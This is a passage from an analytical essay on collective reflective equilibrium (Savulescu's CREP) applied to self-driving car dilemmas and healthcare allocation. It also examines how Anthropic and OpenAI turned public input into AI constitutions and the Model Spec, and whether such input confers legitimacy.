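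People can also answer consistently without having thought carefully. They usually have more practice judging situations they know, such as caring for a sick parent, than ones like a driverless car with failed brakes. Wide agreement doesn't show that people have thought about a question either, because it is easy to hold a view that everyone shares without examining it. Participants' strongest preference in the Moral Machine experiment, for sparing humans over animals, may be an example. Savulescu and colleagues say that future generations may see it as a prejudice.

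### Four preferences and three theories

To illustrate the coherence test, Savulescu and colleagues compare four preferences with three ethical approaches. Three come from the Moral Machine, and the fourth, about disability, comes from the Intensive Care Lifeboat study, a much smaller survey about which infants to save when intensive care is scarce.

| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
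|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Keep |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Open, perhaps only for large gaps |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Save non-disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Open |

The Kantian approach starts from human dignity, which forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Similarly, a German government ethics commission in 2017 prohibited self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. On a strict egalitarian reading, not even the number of people saved matters, and a rescuer who can reach either one person or five should toss a coin, as the philosopher John Taurek argued. In the Lifeboat study, only two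 of 109 people chose to toss a coin rather than save the five.

Contractualists ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person in the dilemma they will be. Savulescu (2025) applies this test to Taurek's case in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the rescuer saves the five, but only a 1/2 chance if the rescuer tosses a coin. A self-interested person would therefore choose saving the greater number, which utilitarians and most of the public also support.

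Similar reasoning applies to age. Suppose that a 20-year-old would live another 60 years and a 60-year-old another 20, and that you are equally likely to be either. If the car always saves the younger person, you can expect 1/2 × 60 = 30 more years. If it always saves the older one, you can expect 10, and if it tosses a coin, you can expect 20. In the Lifeboat study, however, people tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference in life expectancy was small, such as 40 years compared with 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but leave the choice between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old to chance.

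Savulescu and colleagues treat sex as the clear case because all three theories reject using it to decide whom to save, but the veil of ignorance supports this less strongly than they claim. If one man and one woman are in danger and you are equally likely to be either, your chance of surviving is 1/2 whether the car always saves the woman or tosses a coin, so self-interest gives you no reason to prefer the coin. You might prefer it because each person deserves a chance, but Savulescu and colleagues set aside that egalitarian idea when the choice was between saving more people or fewer. A utilitarian might even favour women slightly, since in most countries they live a few years longer. Ignoring sex still seems right, because we can value equal chances when little else is at stake, but this conclusion depends more on that value than on agreement among the three theories.

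We can't tell what the theories imply about disability until the facts are clearer. Utilitarians would give priority to non-disabled people only if disability lowers well-being. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, contrary to what many people assume, and most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. Behind the veil of ignorance, you would have a strong reason to save a conscious version of yourself over a permanently unconscious one, but you might well toss a coin between a sighted and a blind version.

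This example illustrates CREP but is not a full run of it, because no citizens' jury discussed the cars and no policymakers deliberated. Savulescu and colleagues also want ethical theory to influence the questions in surveys. For example, the Moral Machine gave no information about who was responsible for creating the danger, which may matter to a contractualist for its own sake but matters to a utilitarian only through its consequences. The group also wants people to audit the software's choices once the cars are on the road.

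### Who chooses the theories

Counting theories gives the people who choose them a lot of power. Two theories support saving more lives and one opposes it, but adding a second theory that forbids trading lives would make the count two to two. The same count can also lead to different conclusions. Two of the three theories favour the young, as does the public, yet Savulescu and colleagues keep the preference for saving more lives and leave age for further discussion. They may be right, since hardly anyone defends tossing a coin between one life and five, while many people defend treating old and young equally. But then their conclusions depend more on their judgement of how plausible each theory is than on the count.

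The theories aren't independent, either. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which choices behind a veil of ignorance often closely matched utilitarian ones, and the Lifeboat study found no difference between the two on two test scenarios. Savulescu and colleagues don't discuss what this implies for their method. If two theories nearly always agree because they use similar reasoning, the second adds little support beyond the first.

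It is also easy to find support for a popular judgement when there are many theories to choose from. Savulescu describes a survey on ventilators in which the public strongly favoured saving the younger patient even when both would live equally long afterwards. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years, utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer either. Savulescu then appeals to desert, arguing that the younger person deserves more because they have had less of a good life. This argument may be sound, but a deliberator who looks for a new principle whenever the existing ones fail to support the public will rarely find that the public is wrong.

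Savulescu and colleagues limit the choice of theories by favouring those that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, balanced against principles that the public accepts. When theories conflict, they would also let deliberators weight each theory by how well it captures the public's views. This could defeat the purpose of the test. A theory of rights that rules out the cameras would lose weight because the residents want them, and deliberators could then no longer use it to correct the residents' judgement. It would be safer to set the weights beforehand, using the public's views on other issues. For instance, the residents may firmly believe that the police should not punish innocent people.

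### Giving the public's judgements a fair trial

Even experts who use the right theories may reject a judgement that the people who hold it could have defended. Some philosophers who accept reflective equilibrium call this the "fair trial" objection. Suppose a respondent says that cars should save younger people, and an expert dismisses this because it implies saving a 40-year-old over a 41-year-old. The respondent never meant that, but she isn't there to explain. The Lifeboat study could show that people care less about small differences only because it included questions about them.

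These philosophers would prefer to get considered judgements directly from the public. In a well-moderated group, the respondent could hear the objection and decide for herself whether to limit her principle, abandon it or accept the odd result. Experts would then need stronger grounds to overrule her. CREP allows for this, since it includes citizens' juries, but Savulescu and colleagues call for juries only when feasible, and the experts in their illustration rely on survey data.

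Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, goes further and would let the public do the final weighing. Mintz-Woo distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral theory is correct, from weak moral experts, who know several theories that might be correct and can work out what each implies. Philosophers disagree too much for anyone to identify the strong experts reliably, but their training makes them good at working out what theories imply.

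Mintz-Woo objects to using public values only as the initial input to a philosopher's reflection. The philosopher may discard some of them as implausible, or because the speaker expressed them badly. People who have never seen what the rival theories imply also can't compare them. They may reject a theory for an unwelcome consequence without realising that its rivals have the same one. In what Mintz-Woo calls public final reflective equilibrium, philosophers explain what each theory implies, and members of the public then decide which combination of principles and consequences they find most acceptable.

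The proposal is about how individuals form moral beliefs, and Mintz-Woo says it isn't directly about making policy. It also assumes that people want to read moral philosophy, and different readers may reach different conclusions, which somebody would still need to combine. But policymakers using CREP could adapt the proposal by giving a second jury a draft recommendation, together with the theories' verdicts and the reasons for overruling any popular judgement. If the jurors accepted the reasons, the experts could be more confident that they had treated the public fairly. If the jurors rejected them, the experts might have missed an argument, or the jurors might be as prejudiced as the original respondents. Defenders of CREP could reasonably insist that a jury should not have the final say on whether to exclude homeless people.

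### Whether it is still reflective equilibrium

In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a judgement can change a theory. In CREP, when a theory recommends a coin toss between one life and five, the deliberators note that it disagrees with the public but don't revise it. Savulescu and colleagues say they aim to find a policy, not to resolve disagreements between theories. This is sensible for a government that has to regulate cars while philosophers still disagree. But because public judgements can't change the theories, CREP is closer to a test of those judgements against fixed theories than to reflective equilibrium.

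More recently, Savulescu describes bringing theories and intuitions into line by sometimes modifying one and sometimes the other. This is much closer to Rawls's method, but Savulescu concedes that it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify". Rawls's method doesn't settle this either, but a person who revises her own principle can at least tell whether she still believes it, while a policymaker who revises one on behalf of millions of people would have to ask them whether they still do.

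It is also unclear when the deliberators should stop. A single person reaches equilibrium when she no longer wants to change any of her judgements or principles. CREP involves only limited repetition and has no equivalent test, so a committee could stop because it has run out of time or reached the answer it wanted. The committee could at least check whether its recommendation survives small changes, such as leaving out one theory, adding another or using a different survey. The rule about saving more lives would probably survive such changes, but the one about age might not.

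### Ventilators and infection trials

The later applications are in healthcare and medical research rather than AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Savulescu and the bioethicist Dominic Wilkinson drew up a decision procedure for allocating scarce ventilators. The mandatory first step is to consider how much ventilation would improve each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. Savulescu justifies this step by noting that if ten patients with an 80% chance of survival get ventilators, eight survive, but if the ten have a 20% chance, only two do. He adds that a ventilator can treat three times as many patients if each needs it for two weeks instead of six.

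Together, these differences have a large effect. In 12 weeks, one ventilator could treat six patients who each need it for two weeks and have an 80% chance of survival, saving 4.8 of them on average. It could treat only two patients who each need it for six weeks and have a 20% chance of survival, saving 0.4 on average.

After this step, a hospital can add more steps, such as a lottery for patients with similar prospects, or priority by age. The procedure is transparent, so someone who thinks it gives too much weight to survival can see exactly where it does so and propose a change.

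But the procedure was not a complete test of CREP. Savulescu says that the team did not try to make theories and public values cohere. They made saving the greatest number mandatory partly because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine, a survey about cars. Yet Savulescu stresses in the same article that moral judgements depend on context. The team's own public surveys about intensive care and ventilators support the rule much better. They found similar preferences for patients who were more likely to survive and would use the resource for a shorter time.

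*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes an application of CREP to trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Grimwade and colleagues ran two online surveys, one for experts in such trials and one for British citizens. Asking both groups shows where they agree, and CREP gives extra weight to judgements they share. Agreement is less reassuring if both groups have the same blind spot. Experts who run infection trials also have a professional interest in the answer, which Rawls would have counted against them as judges.

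### CREP and referendums

A government that wants the public's view on a moral question could also hold a referendum. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare referendums with CREP in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*. Their case, also from healthcare, is whether people's responsibility for their own ill health should affect how a health service allocates resources.

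A referendum might ask whether smokers should have lower priority for treatment. A voter who would exempt people who began smoking as children could still only answer yes or no, and the result wouldn't show which reasons persuaded the majority. Tsiakiri and colleagues argue that CREP can capture such exceptions and people's reasons, filter out prejudice, and account for disagreement in the resulting policy. They conclude that it can provide stronger substantive political legitimacy than a referendum, especially on contentious ethical questions.

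The point about detail is convincing. A committee drafting a rule on smokers can do much more with reasons and exceptions than with a single percentage. The conclusion about legitimacy is less secure, because it depends on what legitimacy requires. Tsiakiri and colleagues hold that it requires both participation and a policy that matches public views that are responsive to reasons and filtered for bias. CREP is designed to produce such views, so it will do well by that standard. Someone who thinks legitimacy depends mainly on every citizen having an equal say would prefer the referendum, where no expert can discard a vote for being prejudiced. Savulescu is also one of CREP's creators, so an independent comparison would be useful.

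The two procedures can also work together, since CREP ends by passing a policy to the democratic process. British Columbia did something similar with electoral reform when a citizens' assembly deliberated for 11 months and recommended a new voting system, which then failed in a referendum. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* uses this case to argue that a deliberative forum is too small to show reliably what the wider public would consent to. The case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 58% of voters supported the new system and the rules required 60%. The referendum still let the whole electorate accept or reject the assembly's proposal, and a government could put a recommendation from CREP to a vote in the same way.

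## Turning public judgements into rules for an AI system

A company that consults the public about its chatbot usually decides by itself what to do with the answers, unlike a government that puts a CREP recommendation to a vote. The company also has to turn the answers into rules that can guide a language model. Even if almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should be fair, somebody must decide what a fair answer looks like and how much fairness matters when it conflicts with helpfulness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they turned public input into written rules, in enough detail to show where their staff made choices that the participants did not.

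### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution, which is a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) explains each step. During training, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. The model learns from many such choices which kind of answer to give.

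Participants voted on a version of Polis with one modification, which required them to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. The researchers then turned the results into principles, and they could have chosen differently at every step.

| Step | What the researchers did | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Selected 1,002 US adults who already followed the topic | Included other people and explained the technology to them |
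| Start the vote | Wrote 21 seed statements as examples | Avoided borrowing from Anthropic's own constitution |
| Moderate | Cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275 | Kept statements that the model could not yet follow |
| Select | Kept statements with a group-aware consensus of at least 0.723 | Kept them all and weighted each by its support |
| Merge | Combined statements that expressed the same idea | Let repeated ideas count for more |
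| Reword | Turned each statement into an instruction to choose between answers | Written rules with exceptions |

The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. Huang and colleagues doubt that screening for familiarity with generative AI biased the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But having heard of ChatGPT was not enough to take part. People had to have read news about generative AI in the last four months and discussed it with friends or family in the last month. The researchers used the screen because pilots without it attracted more spam.

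Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.) Huang and colleagues think the seed statements are unlikely to have affected the result, since they were only 21 of the 275. But at least nine of the 75 final principles repeat or absorb a seed statement. The researchers had taken seven of the seeds from Anthropic's existing constitution, and five of those seven became principles in the public one. Participants voted for these ideas and might have proposed them anyway. However, the two constitutions share roughly half their concepts, and some of that overlap comes from the researchers' choice of seeds.

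The voters formed two opinion groups, so a statement needed about 85% agreement in each group to reach the cut-off of 0.723 (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). Huang and colleagues set this cut-off by counting 95 different ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but they made the length of the public constitution depend on the length of Anthropic's, not on a view about how much agreement a principle ought to have.

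### Statements the model could not follow

The researchers removed three-quarters of the submitted statements during moderation. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements too garbled to understand, but rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. They also removed statements as irrelevant if changing the constitution could not achieve what the participant wanted. Two examples are "The AI should report illegal activity" and a statement that the AI should be up to date with current events.

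In 2023 this was a reasonable technical decision, because a model that only produces text can't call the police. But "the AI should report illegal activity" is also a contested moral judgement. Some participants would presumably have voted against it, for reasons similar to those of the school counsellor who did not want a chatbot to alert a teenager's parents. Because the statement never reached the vote count, nobody learned how many people agreed with it or whether the two groups differed. AI agents can now search the web and send messages, so the technical objection mostly no longer applies. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks about AI reporting crimes would have to ask again.

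The researchers could have let people vote on such statements but left the results out of the training. A company can act on a judgement about its product without changing the constitution, for example by adding a feature or refusing to build one.

### What merging and rewording changed

Three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion, so that an idea would not gain influence just because several people had submitted it separately. They reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four. Anthropic's own constitution, which did not go through this process, contains the word "harmless" six times.

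Merging statements can also change what they are about. One participant wrote that AI should only be used as a tool for good, which is a demand on the people who use it. The researchers combined this with two other statements into a principle about the AI itself, that it should be oriented towards the good and contribute to the good of humans. This principle does not address misuse by people, such as governments using chatbots for propaganda.

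The last step turned the statements into comparisons, because the training requires a criterion for preferring one answer to another. "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" became an instruction to choose the response that is "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." The participants had asked for a prohibition, but the instruction only ranks two answers, so if both are manipulative, the training still rewards the milder one.

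Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed with one another. They measure the division over a statement as

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

which is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 when everyone is on one side. The median was 0.25, which corresponds, for example, to 87.5% against 12.5%. They take this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That seems too optimistic, because many of the statements are ones that hardly anybody would oppose, such as that AI should be respectful. The seed statements included six on more political values, among them free speech, the needs of marginalised communities, and whether the common good should come before individual liberty. None of the six is in the final constitution. A model trained on it will still get questions about these subjects, and will answer them according to some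 other principle or to what it learned elsewhere in training.

### What the trained models did

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the Standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so any consistent difference between the models should be due to the constitutions. The models date from the same period as Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic released in 2023, so the results are useful mainly as a test of the method.

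| | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harm, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The Public model also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. BBQ contains questions that the model can't answer from the information it has, for example which of two people, one old and one young, forgot an appointment. A biased model might guess that it was the old one. The improvement fits the public constitution, which has a principle about people with disabilities and several about impartiality.

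It is less clear that public involvement was the cause. A constitution written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis on impartiality might have done just as well. To find out what the public added, the researchers would have needed a third constitution, perhaps one written by experts asked to reduce bias.

The two models also differed by 22 points on harm, which is only just significant. The paper's labels make it unclear which model did better, because the score is called "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table. If a higher score means less harm, as the text implies, people preferred the Standard model about 53% of the time, a small disadvantage for the other model if the result holds up.

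On a set of questions from opinion polls, the Public model's answers were two or three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their politics. A developer who judged the use of public input by whether the model agreed with the public would have counted this result as a failure.

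The Public model was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions and had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

### Ranking answers instead of voting on principles

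OpenAI took a different approach in 2025 and asked people to judge examples. It publishes its rules for how models should behave in a long document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the February version already drew partly on external feedback. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people for the new exercise, living in 19 countries, with a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

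Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Ranking actual answers avoids the vagueness of statements like "AI should be respectful". However, OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not raise a problem that no prompt touched on.

To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering. The model was instructed to rank the same four answers according to the document. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

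If the 80% figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would already agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker was trained on human preference data before it was given the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Running the ranker again with no document, or with one that contained the opposite rules, could test this. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be very weak evidence about the Model Spec.

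OpenAI then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, drafted a change, and kept it if the ranker's answers moved closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the material, drafted a change, and had a model check whether the participants' explanations supported it. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI wants to consult more people in future, and a researcher can't read the explanations of a million people.

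The automated method also favors wording that works on the particular model that does the ranking. A rule could raise the agreement score because that model interprets a phrase differently from how a person would. OpenAI notes that the results can change with the underlying model.

### What OpenAI did with the disagreements

OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting some. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, reproduces the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new rule clarifies that this covers content for a broad audience on any political subject, including a specific politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports an update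 to the guidelines on political content.

According to OwnYourAI, many participants also wanted the model to write political content for particular audiences, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not adopt the change on political content because of the risk of mass political targeting. It said it had already intended to allow erotica, but it put this off until it had done more work on safeguards.

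The change OpenAI adopted was therefore a clarification, while it held back two proposals that would have let the model do more. Someone who ranks four answers to a single request for a campaign message sees a harmless favour to one user, without seeing the ten million messages that could each be written to play on a different voter's fears. OpenAI says that its study wasn't designed to bring out such effects. Popular support for the favour is weak evidence that the ten million messages are acceptable, so it would be unfair to conclude that the company ignored people whenever they disagreed with it. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* likewise prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

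However, the participants never heard this argument, and OpenAI never showed them the proposals it drew from their answers. OpenAI lists this among the limits of the exercise, since it may have misinterpreted those answers. A participant who favoured tailored political content might have been thinking of a leaflet about bus fares for pensioners, and might have been happy with a rule that allowed such leaflets and banned all other tailored political content.

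Public input also has less influence on rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, which OpenAI says it is less likely to change. In the April 2025 version, the highest rules were what OpenAI (2025) calls platform-level rules, which take priority over the instructions of developers who build on its models. Below them were defaults that developers could switch off. The public therefore has the best chance of changing a rule that a developer can later override. There is a case for this, because the top rules include limits on catastrophic harm that should not depend on a survey of 1,000 people. But those rules also limit what anyone may ask the model to do, and a person with no other influence over OpenAI might most want a say in them.

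According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments decides whether to approve it. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback since the first version in 2024. But the document doesn't link individual rules to individual public input exercises, so an outsider would struggle to work out how much the 1,000 participants changed the rules.

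Even an adopted rule may not immediately change what users see. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the document and partly because models are used in situations that training didn't cover. The company now publishes tests of how well its models follow each section. These tests compare the model with the rule, so they would not detect a rule that misrepresents what the public wanted.

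### Building principles from people's reasons

It is easy to misjudge why someone preferred an answer. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer briefly asks for a version in English. A longer one identifies the unclear words and asks for more context. The person who judged them preferred the longer answer because the short one seemed snarky and dismissive, but that choice could be mistaken for a preference for detail.

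An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to infer the principles behind people's choices. Bell and colleagues at Duke University developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which instead uses reasons people have written down. Half of its principles come from people's explanations of why they preferred one answer to another, and half from a separate survey in which people described in general terms what values AI should follow.

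A constitution needs to draw on both people's explanations of their reactions to a model's answers and their general descriptions, because people mention different things in each. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the explanations and 11.5% of the general descriptions, and words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. People have little cause to complain about insults and dangerous advice when a model already avoids them, so a constitution built only from reactions to its answers would leave out protections that people take for granted.

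The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or description as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings. For the general descriptions, it uses a form of grouping intended to keep smaller sets of values represented.
3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group.
4. The software scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each source.

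The fourth step decides what survives. For principles from explanations, the score is

score = comparisons predicted correctly / (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9)

A principle about clear answers that is relevant to 200 comparisons and correctly predicts 140 of them would score 140/209, or 0.67. A principle about self-harm that is relevant to six comparisons and correctly predicts all six would score only 6/15, or 0.40. Adding 9 to the denominator prevents principles from ranking highly because of a few lucky guesses, but it also lowers the scores of principles about rare emergencies. The general descriptions can compensate for this because people can use them to name dangers they have never encountered.

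Bell and colleagues score the general principles by how similar the statements in a group are, which they use as a rough substitute for consensus. It is very rough because three people who used almost the same words could outrank a hundred who made the same demand in different ways.

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people two constitutions of ten principles each, one from their new method and one from the earlier method. For governing AI in the United States, 40 people preferred the new constitution, 10 preferred the old one and 1 had no preference. When comparing moral grounding, 43 favored the new constitution, 2 favored the old one and 6 rated them equally.

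This result may not be due to the reasons alone, because the new constitution also had five principles from the general survey and the old one had none. Participants who cited safety, ethics or fairness to explain their choice all preferred the new constitution, and those themes came mostly from the general survey. Comparing the old constitution with one built only from the reasons would have isolated their effect.

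When another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the full lists, the advantage disappeared. The old method's principles scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution partly by how its principles work together. If so, voting on statements one at a time, as on Polis, can't show whether people would accept the whole list.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 11% of the new model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and bias. The researchers call their constitutions only candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before a developer uses them.

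### Strength of feeling, minorities and trade-offs

In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI also asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer, and it published the ratings in January 2026. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). After cleaning, the dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. It comes in a full version and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues intend the dataset for studying models and disagreements, and warn against treating the scores as a measure of quality.

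The four projects preserve different parts of what people told them:

| | Reasons | Strength of feeling | Minority views | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Not collected | Every principle has equal weight | Can block a statement, but not get one in | Left to the model |
| OpenAI | Used to draft changes | Rankings give only an order | Set aside in favour of shared views | Left to staff |
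| Bell and colleagues | Source of half the principles | Not used | Protected in grouping, but not in the final selection | Left to the model |
| Hitzig and colleagues, core version | Turned into criteria | Averaged | Dropped if they conflict with stronger criteria | Mostly removed |

Ratings from −10 to 10 seem to solve the problem of intensity, but only until somebody combines them. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Here is an invented example for the teenager who tells a chatbot that she is in danger:

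| Criterion | Ratings | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of a helpline | 16 people give it 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Asks whether she is safe right now | One person adds it and gives it 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Urges her to tell her parents | Eight people give it 10 and eight give it −10 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

One enthusiastic person counts as much as 16 who mildly agree, because OpenAI didn't show participants each other's criteria and so nobody else could rate hers. The criterion about parents contributes nothing, because opposite views cancel out, as they do in an AMCE. Yet participants care about this criterion most, and it is where a developer most needs to know that any rule will upset half of them. Hitzig and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest reporting results separately for different groups or weightings.

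In one example from the core version, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued. The full list includes a criterion that the answer should state a clear moral objection to discrimination, and another that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold. Participants rated both positively on average, but neither is in the core version, perhaps because they conflict. The four remaining criteria are a warning about legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype, a point about the business advantages of women leaders, and advice against advertising for men only. These are sensible, but the model's designer still has no guidance on whether the model should tell the manager that what he wants to do is wrong.

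Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The core version did as well as the full one, which suggests that four criteria capture most of what the group wants on average. Because the group's ranking is an average, it can fail to show where a minority was worse off.

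Trade-offs are probably the hardest part of public judgement to turn into rules. Under the public constitution, the AI should choose the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter" and also the one that least encourages unlawful acts. Each principle had broad support, but nobody asked participants which should take priority when a user wants to know how to pick a lock. OpenAI's examples came closer to capturing trade-offs, since a participant who ranks four answers has to weigh one consideration against another. But each ranking applies to a single prompt, and a rule covers thousands of prompts that the participant never saw.

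A developer could ask the original participants to review a draft rule, much as a second jury could review a CREP recommendation, and show them several answers the rule would change, including some they might dislike. This looks feasible, because 685 of OpenAI's original participants came back for the CoVal test. OpenAI asked them to rank more answers. It could have explained why its staff had said no to tailored political messages and asked whether participants still wanted them.

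## Whether public input makes a decision legitimate

Suppose OpenAI had gone back to its 1,000 participants, explained its worry about mass political targeting, and found that nearly all of them now agreed with it. A campaigner who wants a tailored leaflet and never heard of the exercise might accept that the rule is sensible and still ask what gives a company and 1,000 strangers the right to set it. She is asking whether the rule is legitimate, which is separate from whether it is good, since even legitimate parliaments often make bad rules.

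### Reasons to think public input helps

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that people should have a say in AI systems that shape their lives because developers otherwise dominate them instead of treating them as equals. Supporters of public involvement often argue instead that it leads to better systems. Wielinga and Buijsman think this is too weak a foundation, because a company that could get equally good results from experts would have no reason to ask anyone else. If a welfare agency perfectly predicted claimants' views on AI decisions and acted on them, the claimants would still have had no part in the decision. On this view, consulting claimants is not enough unless the agency also takes what they say seriously and makes that clear to them.

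Others think only results matter. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Holm, who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that makes referral decisions. That view is more plausible where people agree on what a correct decision would be than where they disagree, as they do about whether a chatbot should tell a teenager's parents that she is in danger.

People can also accept a fair procedure when they dislike its result. Housemates who disagree about getting a dog may all accept a vote, because none of them has a better claim to decide than the others. Gabriel (2020) applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone, so building AI systems to follow it would impose it on people who reasonably disagree.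 He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. Good arguments can justify a principle, but a democratic process can also show that people have endorsed it, and he thinks this endorsement makes it binding in a way it otherwise would not be.

Finally, an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different reasons, can widen support for that rule. Gabriel's example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights reduce harm. Consensus on AI is harder to find. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But the documents defined the principles differently, so the agreement may be only in the wording. The largest share of the documents also came from companies.

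An overlapping consensus also doesn't require anyone to take part. A philosopher working alone could find a rule that Kantians, utilitarians and contractualists all have reason to accept. By Gabriel's distinction, she would have shown that the rule is justified, but not that anyone had endorsed it. The same is true of a CREP recommendation until the democratic process approves it.

### Participants whom nobody authorised

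OpenAI alone chose the people who ranked its model's answers, and the campaigner can't vote them out the way voters can remove the legislators they elect.

The best reply to the objection that nobody elected the participants is that nobody elects a jury either. If everyone has an equal chance of serving, the jurors have no special claim to power, and nobody else has been unfairly passed over. But random selection only justifies choosing these 12 people over another 12. A jury's authority to decide at all comes from the law, which also limits what it can decide and lets a higher court correct some of its mistakes. Consultations about AI usually lack that legal basis, and most don't select people at random. For example, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 exercise, excluded people who had not been following the news about generative AI.

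A more modest reply is that the participants only give advice, and advisers don't need anyone's authorisation. This seems right, but it means that whoever takes the advice must already have the authority to make the rule. If OpenAI had no right to set a rule before the consultation, advice from 1,000 people would not give it one.

### A sponsor that controls both ends

The sponsor of a consultation usually chooses the question, recruits the participants and moderates what they write. Most participants in Collective Constitutional AI could not vote on the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the researchers had already removed it. OpenAI's participants saw only prompts that OpenAI had picked.

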